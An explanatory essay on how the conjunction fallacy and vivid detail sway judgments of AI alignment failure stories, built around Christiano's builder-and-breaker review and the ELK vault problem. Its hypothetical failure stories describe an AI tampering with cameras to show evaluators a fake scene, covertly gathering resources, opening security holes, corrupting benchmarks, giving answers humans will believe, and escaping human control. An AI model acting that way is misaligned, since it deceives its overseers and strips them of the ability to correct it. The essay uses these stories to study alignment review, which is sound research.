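# Cognitive biases in judging the plausibility of detailed AI failure stories

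## How failure stories decide whether an alignment proposal passes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of its output consists of alignment proposals, which are methods for training or running an AI system so that it behaves as intended. Researchers can test some proposals by experiment, but others concern systems more capable than any that exist. For those, researchers have to reason through what would happen if a developer followed the proposal.

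One way to evaluate an alignment proposal is adversarial review, in which reviewers search for ways the proposal could fail. They write up what they find as a failure story, a step-by-step account of how a developer could follow the proposal and still end up with a badly misaligned system. The proposal goes back for repair if someone can tell a plausible story of this kind, and counts as promising if nobody can after long effort. The verdict therefore depends on what people find plausible, and psychologists have known for decades that detail, vividness and how the possibilities are listed all sway such judgments.

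### The builder and breaker loop

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this approach in a 2021 post. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most methods for avoiding this depend on facts that nobody knew: what neural networks learn, how they generalize to new situations, and how they change as developers make them larger. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out, so he considered the worst case and looked for a method about which he could tell no plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. The method also had to be competitive, meaning cheap enough that developers would not choose an unaligned alternative instead.

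This standard is demanding, but it lets researchers work quickly. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also reason about simple or extreme toy cases, because a worst-case method has to work in those too. Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that passes.

His worked example starts from a plain form of human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts on it. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks, and a further model learns to predict their ratings. In use, the system searches for plans whose predicted videos would score well. Christiano's failure story runs as follows:

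1. The predictive model comes to represent the world more accurately than the human evaluators do.
2. Some of the available plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model and that people can neither see nor understand.
3. That influence makes it possible to tamper with the cameras, so that they show a fiction that convinces anyone watching.
4. The fiction can look much better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage it.

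The evaluators see a world that is going well. Christiano also suggested details that could fill in the story. The system might change some configuration files in a way that opens security holes people do not recognize, and it might send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

He thought failures of this sort were pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off, but he did not use that estimate when reviewing the proposal. He could see no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to set plain human feedback aside and look for something better.

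The next candidate gave the evaluators AI assistants that could point out consequences of a plan they had missed. Christiano found a failure story for that too. A predictive model might learn about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, through a training process too large to break into pieces that assistants could carry out. The assistants would then lack the knowledge needed to recognize the bad plan, and developers who refused to rely on the model would fall behind those who relied on it. So he moved to a third candidate, which searches for models of the world that a human can understand, and began looking for a story in which it fails.

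If Christiano can't think of a failure story, he first tries to defeat the whole family of algorithms at once. If he can't, he specifies the algorithm more exactly, because a precise target is easier to attack. If he still can't find a way for the precise algorithm to fail, it is ready for someone to build and try. If every candidate looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, he returns to the failure stories and checks whether they are coherent. He may then write down a new assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. He may also try to merge the stories into a single account of why alignment is impossible in the worst case, which he would count as a second kind of success.

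*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this loop into a game between a builder, who offers proposals, and a breaker, who looks for failure stories against them. The proposals aim to get a model to report what it knows about events its sensors do not show. In the toy case, a small version of the camera story, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and some of its possible actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. In an example round, the builder proposes to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about the vault, on cases easy enough for humans to be sure of the answers. The breaker specifies a test case, that is, one way the predictive model and the human might each reason about the world. The builder then describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that case. The breaker replies with a bad reporter that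 training could produce instead, one that gives whatever answer a human watching the video would believe. The two reporters give identical answers on the easy cases, so the training data cannot separate them.

The builder can also argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, usually by demanding more detail and looking for inconsistencies. If the builder wins that argument, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise the builder needs a new algorithm. One person can play both parts, as Christiano describes doing in his day-to-day work.

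### What makes a story plausible

Christiano calls a story "plausible" if there is some way to fill in the remaining details that is consistent with everything he knows about the world. This is a much weaker requirement than being probable. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if a predictive model could work in the way the breaker describes, the training strategy must not fail in that case, "regardless of how likely that is". They added that they were open to counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely.

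Applied strictly, the criterion should protect a reviewer from mistakes about probability, since checking a story for contradictions doesn't require estimating how likely anything is. But nobody can fill in every detail of a story about the world, so reviewers fill in some and then judge whether the rest could follow. Sometimes Christiano has an argument that it could, for example that a large enough model would certainly be able to compute some quantity, and sometimes he relies on a rougher sense of conviction. The biases can enter when reviewers make this judgment. The difference between judging consistency and judging probability also limits what the psychology can establish, because many of the relevant experiments asked people how probable an event was, and applying the results to someone judging whether a story is consistent takes a further inference.

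Alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned this point in the comments under Christiano's post. He wrote that one worry seemed to apply to every proposal, which was that developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. He asked what would stop a breaker from giving that answer every time.

Christiano replied that a failure story should describe how something bad comes about. One could start with the trivial story that the algorithm did not work and disaster followed, but then had to say concretely how the model thinks and why that leads it to do harm. Shah answered with a template. Developers train a model *M* to do task *X* using algorithm *A*. In designing *A*, they fail to consider some circumstance *C*. The model learns a heuristic *H* that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in *C*.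 Then *C* occurs. Shah did not claim that this was probable. He also conceded that he usually could not fill in the letters when the overseers had strong AI help, since they could presumably think of anything he could. Still, the template was consistent with everything he knew, which appeared to be enough to meet Christiano's criterion.

Christiano said that he basically starts with a trivial story like this, then asks what about *H* and *C* causes the catastrophe. He agreed that this takes discretion. Trivial stories are certainly plausible, so a reviewer who accepted them would reject every proposal. But a model may have a billion parameters, so a reviewer who insisted on specifying it fully would never finish. Christiano takes a middle course in which he can ask for more detail on any part of the story, but only a limited number of times before he has to admit that it seems plausible enough.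 Shah said he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but added that this was a comment on his own abilities and not a judgment of the method.

The disagreement is small, and both men treated it that way, but it has large consequences for review. A reviewer who accepts any failure story without question will reject every proposal, while one who always asks for more detail will never find a story complete enough to reject any. The outcome therefore depends on when the reviewer stops asking questions, which is determined only by the reviewer's sense that the story has become convincing. Two careful people could stop at different points and reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal.

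The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon applied the method to outsiders' work. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies for the vault problem. To win, an entry had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that a breaker would need to find a new one. The organizers acknowledged that the situations in those counterexamples might never arise in practice, that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise", and that they would award prizes at their own discretion. ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, $274,000 in all. These results show that people can run the game at some scale, but they don't measure how consistently the judges ran it. That would require separate judges to score the same entries without seeing each other's verdicts.

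The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its published agenda. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically by analyzing the algorithm it has learned, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in samples of its behavior. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. If that worked, a calculation would replace much of what the reviewer did in 2021 by judging plausibility. The method does not work yet. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

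Failure stories are still in use. In his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues for the new agenda partly by telling one. In the story, developers penalize bad behavior in training, and the model learns to seek reward and avoid penalties. Escaping human control becomes a way to cheat without being penalized, and a sufficiently powerful system then prevents people from noticing or from taking back control. This closely resembles the camera story, and readers have to decide in much the same way whether to believe it.

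### Three judgments and two kinds of error

A reviewer who works with failure stories makes three separate judgments, and a bias that distorts one of them may leave the others alone.

One question about a single story is whether it could happen. Could the system in the camera story gain influence unseen and stage a false scene for the cameras, or does some step contradict what is known about machine learning or cameras?

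When nobody has found a failure story, the reviewer must also judge whether the proposal is sound or people have looked in the wrong places. Christiano never expected to prove his method safe. At best, he thought, he would have some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. Those failed attempts are good evidence only if the people searching would probably have found a story if one existed, and to judge that, the reviewer has to consider possibilities nobody has described.

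The last judgment is of overall risk, which is how likely the proposal is to end badly, including in ways nobody has described. The worst-case method does not require this probability, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a system or where to put research money needs it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces an interview from November and reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Estimates like these draw on many stories at once, and looking for contradictions alone would not produce them.

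Reviewers make a false rejection when they drop a proposal because of a failure story that does not deserve belief, and a false acceptance when they pass a proposal after missing or dismissing a real way it could fail. Review is harsher when it produces more false rejections and laxer when it produces more false acceptances.

What a story needs to "deserve belief" depends on the purpose of the review. Under Christiano's worst-case rule, an unlikely story can legitimately defeat a proposal, so a rejection is false only if the story contains a contradiction that nobody caught. Someone choosing a method to use next year would also count it as a false rejection if a good method lost to a coherent story with a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Evidence that people overestimate the probability of detailed stories matters directly for this second reviewer. It matters for the worst-case reviewer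 only if people also judge a story more coherent because it feels likely, which seems plausible but is a separate claim.

The consequences differ as well. A false rejection is partly reversible, because a researcher who runs out of ideas rechecks the old failure stories. Until then, the error compounds, because the builder treats the danger as established, adds machinery to avoid it, and starts the next round from the more complicated proposal. After a few rounds, the builder may be working on an odd kind of proposal, having abandoned a simple method that an experiment could have shown to work.

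Experiments provide a further check on proposals that were wrongly accepted, since a method that survives on paper still has to work in code. Christiano allowed that practical work could reveal unanticipated failures, though he thought it more likely to reveal places where reality does not quite match the theory. But Christiano and colleagues chose worst-case reasoning because they feared that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, with little warning and little time to respond. Experiments may reveal those failures too late.

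A bias toward believing detailed stories can make review either too harsh or too lenient. People sometimes judge a detailed event more probable than a plainer event that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In the camera example, a breaker who mentions the configuration files and the email may therefore persuade a reviewer who would not have been convinced by the four steps alone. But a builder's account of how training will lead, stage by stage, to an honest reporter is also a detailed chain of events, and a reviewer swayed by the detail will pass the proposal too easily. A striking failure story can even cause both problems, by sinking the proposal it was aimed at and by leaving reviewers of the next one so focused on cameras that they never ask what else could go wrong.

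## The conjunction fallacy and the pull of added detail

The events in a failure story are joined by "and", so the story obeys the conjunction rule, the law that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The proof takes one line:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B)

The inequality holds because a probability can't be negative, whether or not A and B are independent and however the probabilities were estimated. Each detail a breaker adds therefore lowers the story's probability, or leaves it unchanged if the story could not have happened without that detail. Christiano's criterion of plausibility works similarly. Any further details consistent with the longer story are also consistent with the shorter story inside it, so if the longer story passes, the shorter one does too.

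People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), and tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems.

### Linda and the physicians

Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Among undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85 percent of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several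 advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman cut the list to those two statements and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, and 85 percent still chose the feminist bank teller. The researchers had expected people who saw both statements to notice that one included the other. Statistical training did help when the comparison was this plain. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent committed the fallacy.

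Knowledge of the subject matter gave less protection. Two groups of practicing internists, 103 in all, ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in the lungs after gallbladder surgery. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91 percent of the physicians ranked the pair as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed another 24 physicians their own errors in a group discussion, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. These results give no reason to expect that knowing machine learning well protects a reviewer from the same mistake.

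### How a detail adds belief

Tversky and Kahneman traced the errors to two mechanisms. One is that people judge how probable an event is by how closely it resembles their idea of the person or process behind it. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements about Linda by how closely she resembled a typical member of each class, and 85 percent put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

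A detail can make a story more convincing through resemblance without making the rest of the story more likely. In one problem, participants read about a policeman prone to violence. They ranked the claim that he was in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect above the claim that he was in the heroin trade. The assault had no causal link to the drugs, but it made the whole accusation sound more like him.

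The other mechanism is causal connection. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a survey of men's health. Fifty-eight percent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The researchers then changed the statement to pair Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, Mr. G. Both parts were as probable as before, but the age could no longer help explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29 percent.

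Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more probable. In another problem, 171 students read about Mr. P., a meek and somewhat secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible findings, with 1 as the most probable. For half of them, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The mean rank was 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it. The motive rules out killings from revenge or in self-defense, so it can only make the finding less probable. Yet 50 percent of the students who read the version with the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with only 23 percent of those who read the version without it.

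After trying other problems of this type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive or cause tends to raise belief in an act under three conditions:

- it offers a reasonable explanation of the act;
- it seems fairly likely on its own;
- it isn't obvious, meaning that it doesn't come to mind as soon as someone mentions the act.

They then turned to predictions, which are closer to what a breaker offers. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probabilities of events in 1983. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a California earthquake that caused a flood that deadly. In July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend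 diplomatic relations, and others judged the chance of that happening along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Another question was about a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in prices. The geometric means of the estimates were as follows.

| Event in 1983 | Event alone | With the added cause | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly flood (with earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 | 0.9 points |
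| Broken relations (with invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 | 0.33 points |
| Fall in oil use (with price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 | 0.14 points |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations would have been quite likely if Soviet troops had marched into Poland, and that high probability raises people's estimate for the two events together. They thought the oil question had a smaller effect than the Poland question because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil use already thinks of higher prices, so mentioning them adds little. This fits the condition that the cause should not be obvious.

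### Two versions of the camera story

The same analysis applies to a failure story. A bare version of the camera story might run:

> The system gains influence that people can't see, and it tampers with the cameras so that the evaluators watch a false scene.

A breaker could tell it this way instead:

> The system has already learned to give evaluators the answers they like. A staged scene can score higher than any real outcome, so the system looks for a way to stage one. It changes configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody recognizes, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. In its third week of use, it gains influence people can't see and tampers with the cameras so that the evaluators watch a false scene.

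The clause about scores meets all three conditions. It gives the system's motive for tampering with the cameras, it seems likely on its own to anyone who accepts that a film can look better than reality, and a newcomer would probably not have thought of it. An experienced alignment researcher has met the idea many times, so for that reader the detail resembles the price of oil and should add less. If the search is bound to favor high scores, nearly every version of the tampering has this motive, so mentioning it hardly lowers the story's probability.

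The configuration files and the email explain how a system could gain influence unseen, so the tampering feels like a natural consequence. But these details also exclude every other route, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. The short version covers all of these routes, so a reader who finds the long version more probable has judged one route more likely than all the routes combined.

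The opening sentence about pleasing answers makes the story more convincing because it shows the system in character, much as the assault did for the policeman. This effect comes from resemblance, so it would remain even if flattering evaluators had no causal connection to tampering with cameras. The detail about the third week doesn't make the story more convincing, because it neither fits the system's character nor causes anything, but it may lower the story's probability more than any other clause.

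Details can also make a story seem less plausible. Participants who read that Bill was dull and unimaginative thought it less probable that he was bored by music and played jazz than that either detail alone was true. If a breaker gave the system a long record of reporting its own mistakes, some readers would probably find the failure story less plausible too. The prediction that fitting details make a failure story more plausible is based on studies of suspects and floods, and measuring the size of the effect among alignment reviewers would require a separate experiment.

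### Did the participants make a mistake?

Critics have proposed several interpretations under which the participants made no error. In the simplest, someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to imply that she is not a feminist. Ranking the longer statement higher would then not violate any rule of probability.

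Tversky and Kahneman tested this reading in several ways. They asked people to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which makes sense even when one event includes the other, and 82 percent rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57 percent still committed the fallacy. They also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

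Another version of the Linda problem used separate groups. People who saw "bank teller" never saw "feminist bank teller," so they had no reason to assume that "bank teller" meant "not a feminist." People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, made this argument in a post quoted in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019). The forecasters also saw only one version each.

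Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, looked instead at how people understand the word "probable". In ordinary speech it can mean credible or plausible, or that the evidence points a certain way. Listeners expect what they are told to be relevant. If the question were about mathematical probability, the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule settles the answer without it. A sensible listener therefore picks a meaning that makes the sketch relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom violated the rule, and then asked them to explain the task to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word for probability. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 violators offered no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, and the students explained the word after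 they had answered, so some may have been describing a choice they had already made.

The betting experiments avoid the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, so it is always at least as good a bet. But the longer sequence has a larger share of green and looks more like the die. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on it. When other students could bet $10 on either statement about Linda, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller, which is well below the usual rate but still a majority.

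Even if Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right about what the students meant, their point does little to solve the problem for adversarial review. Students who took "probable" to mean "a credible story" found the feminist bank teller the more credible story, and a reviewer deciding when to stop asking a breaker for more detail relies on much the same impression. The students may have correctly answered a different question, but a reviewer who uses that impression in place of a consistency check or a risk estimate has made a mistake.

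### What replications found

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman later designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to test whether the ambiguity of the word "and" caused the fallacy. "Bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone who belongs to either group, while "bank tellers and are feminists" is harder to read that way. The questions also asked for a number of people out of 100, which Hertwig expected to remove the effect. Two of the three experiments came out as Kahneman predicted for Linda, but only one did for a second character, James.

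In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a preregistered study with 1,032 online participants. Different groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, and 19.6 with the stricter wording "and are". The effect persisted, and the change of wording made no detectable difference.

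Unlike the Linda problem, the James problem did not produce a conjunction effect. The sketch describes James as a rebellious man from a bohemian family who went to Asia to learn crafts, and the unlikely statement was that he is a Republican. Participants guessed that 18.4 of 100 such people were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues pointed out that the added detail suited James less well than Linda's suited her. On average, participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. If that explains the difference, a breaker gains from adding details that fit strongly, but gains little from details that fit only fairly well.

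The form of the question also changes how often people commit the fallacy. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) collects rates from earlier work. In problems like Linda's, 70 percent of people committed the fallacy when they rated probabilities from 0 to 100, compared with 22 percent when they estimated numbers out of 100. In another task, a single player competed against a pair who both had to draw a winning poker chip, and everyone could see the odds. Nine percent of people wrongly favored the pair when the single player was likely to win, and 29 percent did when he was not. Marshall and Meins also ran three preregistered studies with the poker chips and with descriptions of people. Adults who made more errors on one task tended to make more on the other, which suggests that reading too much into a description does not explain the whole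 effect.

*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reaches a more skeptical conclusion, that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. Its experiments used the Linda problem with mild incentives and found significantly fewer violations than Tversky and Kahneman had. The rate fell dramatically when participants could consult each other, and groups of three did better than pairs.

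That conclusion applies only partly to adversarial review. Reviewers often work in groups and care about the answer. But discussion can expose the error when people see the shorter event beside the longer one, whereas a breaker normally tells only one version of a failure story, so the reviewer, like the forecasters, has nothing to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought such single-version tests reflected everyday reasoning more realistically. They also found that small changes to a question about heart attacks sharply reduced the error rate, so the bias can be reduced.

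### Evidence, coherence and new information

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed that people who break the conjunction rule are responding to confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of a claim, rather than to resemblance. Suppose that before anyone reads the sketch, Linda has a 2 percent chance of being a bank teller and a 0.4 percent chance of being a feminist bank teller. After reading it, a careful judge might put these at 1 percent and 0.8 percent. The sketch has halved the first probability and doubled the second, so it counts against "bank teller" and supports "feminist bank teller", even though "bank teller" is still more probable. Crupi and colleagues still considered this a fallacy, because people who report support when asked for probability give a wrong answer.

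The evidence for this account is mixed. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) reports experiments in which the conditions Crupi and colleagues had set out seemed to encourage the fallacy. But in some cases, people also committed it when those conditions were absent. Tentori and other collaborators later ran experiments in which confirmation appeared to matter more than the probability of the added detail. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies a confound in those experiments: the confirmed details were also more relevant to the conversation, and relevance alone raises the rate of errors.

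*A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) offers a rival explanation that matters more for Christiano's kind of review. It attributes both the resemblance cases and the causal ones to how well the parts of a story hang together. A reviewer checking a failure story for contradictions could easily confuse this coherence with consistency. Extra details can make a story more coherent but cannot remove a contradiction that was already there. If the coherence account is right, the pull of detail affects even a reviewer who never asks how probable the story is, because a story that fits together well may feel as though someone has checked it.

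Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that explanations based on confirmation and on coherence both make counterintuitive predictions in situations that experimenters have not yet tested. In May 2026, Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, described the fallacy's cognitive roots as unclear and noted that most studies rely on ambiguous stories. All of these accounts predict that people will favor a story whose added details fit, so the dispute over causes has little effect on the practical prediction.

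Another objection is that a named cause can give forecasters new information. A forecaster who considers only a break in relations may never think of Poland, while one who reads about an invasion learns of a way the break could happen. If an invasion is reasonably likely, a higher estimate is the right response. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go further in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, arguing that the conjunction rule assumes everyone shares the same knowledge, whereas people who hear about real events expect to learn from them. They propose that people judge likelihood by how little an outcome would surprise them, and they prove that this quantity does not obey the rule. For example, four heads in a row are more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, even though the longer sequence is less probable. In their experiments, the conjunction effect weakened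 when they rephrased the problems so that participants had nothing to learn, and also when participants could find out how the scenario worked.

People may well track surprise, but it is a poor guide to a bet or to a decision about deploying a system. Tversky and Kahneman had considered the idea in 1983. They wrote that it is more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than that she lost it and went on to win the match, but that it would be absurd to bet on the second report because it is less surprising. The conjunction rule also still applies after new information arrives. A forecaster who learns about the Polish route should raise the estimate for a break in relations too, and that estimate must be at least as high as the one for the invasion and the break together.

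The objection is right on a narrower point, which is that no forecaster contradicted himself and the gap between the groups doesn't show which group was wrong. The group that read about Poland may have estimated too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because it had overlooked a real danger. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities this small. The same doubt applies to a breaker's story. If a reviewer learns from the configuration files about a weakness that the bare version left hidden, the reviewer's belief should rise, and a rejection that follows isn't a false one.

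### Detailed futures and the size of the effect

*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) used the forecasters' result to argue against elaborate predictions about the future. Yudkowsky asked how the forecasters could have done better when none of them saw both versions. He answered that they should have been wary of the word "and", cutting their estimates by a factor of at least four when they saw it. He added that it might also have helped them to think of other reasons for a break in relations.

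Yudkowsky suggested measuring improbability in bits and adding them up, where each bit halves the probability. If one claim has one bit of improbability and another has four, together they have five, or 1 chance in 32, provided that neither affects the other. He thought that people average the improbabilities instead, so that a likely claim makes up for an unlikely one. In one story he criticized, humanity slides into a war fought with nanotechnology after China refuses an arms control agreement. He wanted the storyteller to explain how anyone could know that the country would be China.

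Alignment researchers have adopted the lesson. *Burdensome details*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, where they publish their work, states that each added detail needs enough evidence of its own, while a storyteller who leaves a detail open can add up the probabilities of the different ways it could turn out. For the camera story, that means removing the configuration files unless there is some reason to expect that route in particular. The probability of the bare version then includes every way of gaining influence unseen.

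A breaker could fairly answer that the files were only an example, and that the claim was always that something like this would happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stirring the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. They gave two reasons. Added detail makes a scenario seem more likely, and people tend to favor plans that proceed by likely steps over failures that can happen in many unlikely ways.

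For a single failure story, then, the effect mostly helps the breaker. Details that fit the story make the danger seem more likely than a plain statement of it would, and a reviewer who mistakes that impression for evidence will reject some proposals that should have been kept. In the forecasts, adding the invasion of Poland multiplied the average estimate by 3.4 but raised it by only a third of a percentage point.

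The ratio may understate the inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman noted that an event should be more probable than any one of its versions, often by a wide margin. If an invasion of Poland accounted for half the probability of a break in relations, the estimate for the break should have been twice the estimate for the two together. In that case, the forecasters' figures were off by a factor of almost seven. But Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed these problems to produce errors, so the size of the errors can't serve as a standard correction for failure stories in general.

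A change like this affects the verdict when it crosses the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a proposal. A reviewer who rejects any proposal with a failure story likelier than 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent, would reject one at 0.47 percent but not at 0.14 percent. Someone choosing between two proposals that each have a 30 percent chance of ending badly can ignore that difference of a third of a percentage point.

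## Whether filling in details tests a story or only makes it convincing

Christiano fills in the details of a failure story to check it for contradictions. Tversky and Kahneman found that people believe a story more readily when it contains details that fit. The details a reviewer adds when following Christiano's procedure could therefore convince them of the story before they find its contradictions.

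Christiano suggested other details for the camera story besides the configuration files and the email. One could explain how corrupting the sensors leads to a higher score. For example, developers might be training the AI to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance. One could also specify how the system plans and what share of the budget goes to human ratings of its plans. He expected that filling in such details would reveal that some abstract stories were incoherent, and that others implied odd things about the world that he might want to rule out.

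### One consistent version is enough

The method and the psychology can both be right, because they concern different claims. Consider a general failure, such as a system corrupting the measurements people use to judge it, and one detailed version of it, such as the story about the cluster. The conjunction rule implies that the detailed version can't be more probable than the general failure, and it may be far less probable. But if the detailed version is consistent, so is the general failure, so even a very unlikely story can still show that the general failure is possible.

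Computer scientists often argue this way. To show that an algorithm can be slow, a theorist describes a hard case, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two edges between them, though nobody expects to encounter that exact graph. Christiano drew this comparison himself but noted that a theorist can list every vertex and edge if someone objects, while no one can fully specify a story about the world. He conceded that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, though he thought the difference was usually one of degree. Christiano and colleagues compared a vague counterexample to an informal proof that a mathematician expects to be able to formalize. If someone tried and failed to make the counterexample precise, the group would take that as a sign that it had trusted its intuitions too far.

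In practice, a reviewer knows only that nobody has found a contradiction in a version of the story so far, and that version may still be inconsistent. For many open conjectures in mathematics, nobody can find a contradiction in either the conjecture or its denial, yet one of the two must be false.

It also matters who chooses the details. Tversky and Kahneman picked additions that suited Linda or helped explain a heart attack. A builder who is losing a round will ask about whatever part of the story looks weakest, and the breaker has to answer with something specific. Christiano noticed that his stories tended to feel stranger as he made them more concrete, the reverse of what happened with Linda. This suggests that details mostly test a story when a builder demands them and mostly make it more convincing when a breaker volunteers them. The test is weaker when one person plays both parts,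 as Christiano often does, because that person already knows which questions they can answer.

### Possible at all, or likely enough to matter

Whether a reviewer should care about a far-fetched story depends on what would cause it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes two situations that alignment researchers often confuse. In the first, something is working against the people in charge. If ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find a trick they miss, even if harmful actions are rare among all possible actions. In the second, a process that isn't hostile happens to produce something bad. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, not to make it dangerous. If half the models it could produce were aligned, developers would have a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. The risk here depends on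 how common dangerous models are, so showing that one could exist isn't enough to judge it.

A single failure story can involve both situations. In the camera story, maybe only one plan in a billion would fool the evaluators, but the system searches for plans that score well, so it is likely to find one. In the vault game, Christiano and colleagues said it wasn't obvious whether training would find the honest reporter or the bad one. Someone deciding whether to use the method would want to know how likely each outcome is.

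Even there, Christiano's worst-case standard ignores how likely the story is. The post justifies this by analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. On this view, a reviewer can agree that a story is far-fetched and still want a proposal that would work if it happened.

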